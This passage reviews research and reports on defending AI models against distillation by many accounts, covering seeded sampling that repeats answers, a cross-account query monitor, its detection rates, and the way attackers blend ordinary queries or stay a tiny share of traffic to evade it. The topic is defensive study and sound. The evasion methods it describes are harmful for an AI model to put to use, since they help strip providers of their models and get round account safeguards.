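Altering answers makes them somewhat less useful to customers, and monitoring accounts individually fails when an attacker has hundreds. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) look for a defence that does not harm anyone with a single account. A model's answer depends on the question and on random numbers that the owner controls.

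The owner sorts questions into many groups by meaning and counts how many questions each account has asked from each group. The group and the count together determine the random numbers used to generate the answer. An account's first question about linear equations gets one set of numbers and its second gets another, so a customer sees normal, varied answers. But every account's first question in that group gets the same set, so an attacker who starts with the same question on 50 accounts receives the same answer 50 times.

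A clone learns less from repeated answers than from fresh ones. For the simplest case, with no questions, Diao and colleagues prove a bound on the clone's error on new data. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT) when K accounts each draw T independent samples, but only in proportion to 1/√T under the defence. With 50 accounts, the two rates differ by a factor of about seven. When the attacker does ask questions, the defence's effect depends on how few groups those questions fall into.

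In their language tests, the attacker asked each question in ten different wordings, and questions from the same group shared random numbers 70% of the time:

| Test | Clone model | Before training | After, no defence | After, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| Harder maths (MATH) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
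| Programming (HumanEval) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The clones kept between 55% and 75% of their gains, though for school maths the paper's text reports a larger effect than these accuracies imply. The defence mainly removes the benefit of asking nearly the same thing many times, and Diao and colleagues acknowledge that it weakens as an attacker's questions spread over more groups. It also affects honest teams that run the same tests from several accounts, and Diao and colleagues suggest a separate arrangement for them.

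An owner can also look for groups of accounts whose queries differ from past traffic in the same way. The monitor in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* represents each account's difference from the previous month's traffic as a vector, and searches for a group of accounts whose vectors point in the same direction. Mixing ordinary queries into an account shortens its vector but barely changes the direction.

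The paper's final test used 17 weeks of chat held out from the design, with 50 attacking accounts. When the accounts sent only generated maths questions, the monitor caught the campaign every week. When half of the questions were ordinary ones, it caught 57% of campaigns in small samples of accounts and 96% in whole weekly populations, with false alarms in at most 1.9% of cases. It caught at most 4% of the campaigns designed to be least detectable. An honest group running a standard maths test from ten accounts also triggered the monitor every week, so an alarm shows only that some accounts share an unusual interest.

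Attackers also made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in the small samples. When they made up 2.5% or less, the paper found no detector that caught most attackers without frequent false alarms. At a large provider, the share would be far below 2.5%.

Evading detection reduced the attacker's gains, but only when the clone did not already have the skill being copied. A very small model that could solve 3.5% of the maths problems gained 10.4 points from 3,000 generated questions and their answers, but no campaign that escaped every detector gained more than 4.4 points. A slightly larger model that already had the skill gained 9.8 points from just 100 questions, and natural-looking questions worked as well as any. These gains come from tiny models and 400 test problems, so they are better evidence of the pattern than of its size.

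### What providers report

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it traced them through network addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, none of the three had replied publicly when the article appeared. Computer Weekly reported that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to US lawmakers around the same time.

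In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) allege that those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, extracted billions of tokens from American models, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies accept that distillation itself is a legitimate technique.

The agencies recommend three measures:

- AI companies should look for suspicious prompts, accounts and behaviour. The signs include heavy use relative to the subscription, new accounts that go straight to their maximum, and traffic on the scale of a large business.
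- They should subtly alter the answers to suspected distillers.
- Model providers, cloud platforms and resellers should share what they find.

The usage signs work whether or not a question looks natural. Altering answers is riskier because it depends on suspecting the right accounts. The advisory gives no false-alarm rate for any of its signs, and a wrongly suspected customer would receive worse answers without knowing it.

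*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* cites two campaigns from another Anthropic report, dated 10 September 2026. One, the largest Anthropic had reported, made more than 151 million exchanges in three months through over 3,500 accounts, or several hundred per account per day. Anthropic linked the accounts because they all used one fixed prompt, the same kind of repetition that made QEDKS detectable.

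The other campaign forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, about six per account per day. Real customers had written these queries, so nobody had to synthesise them.
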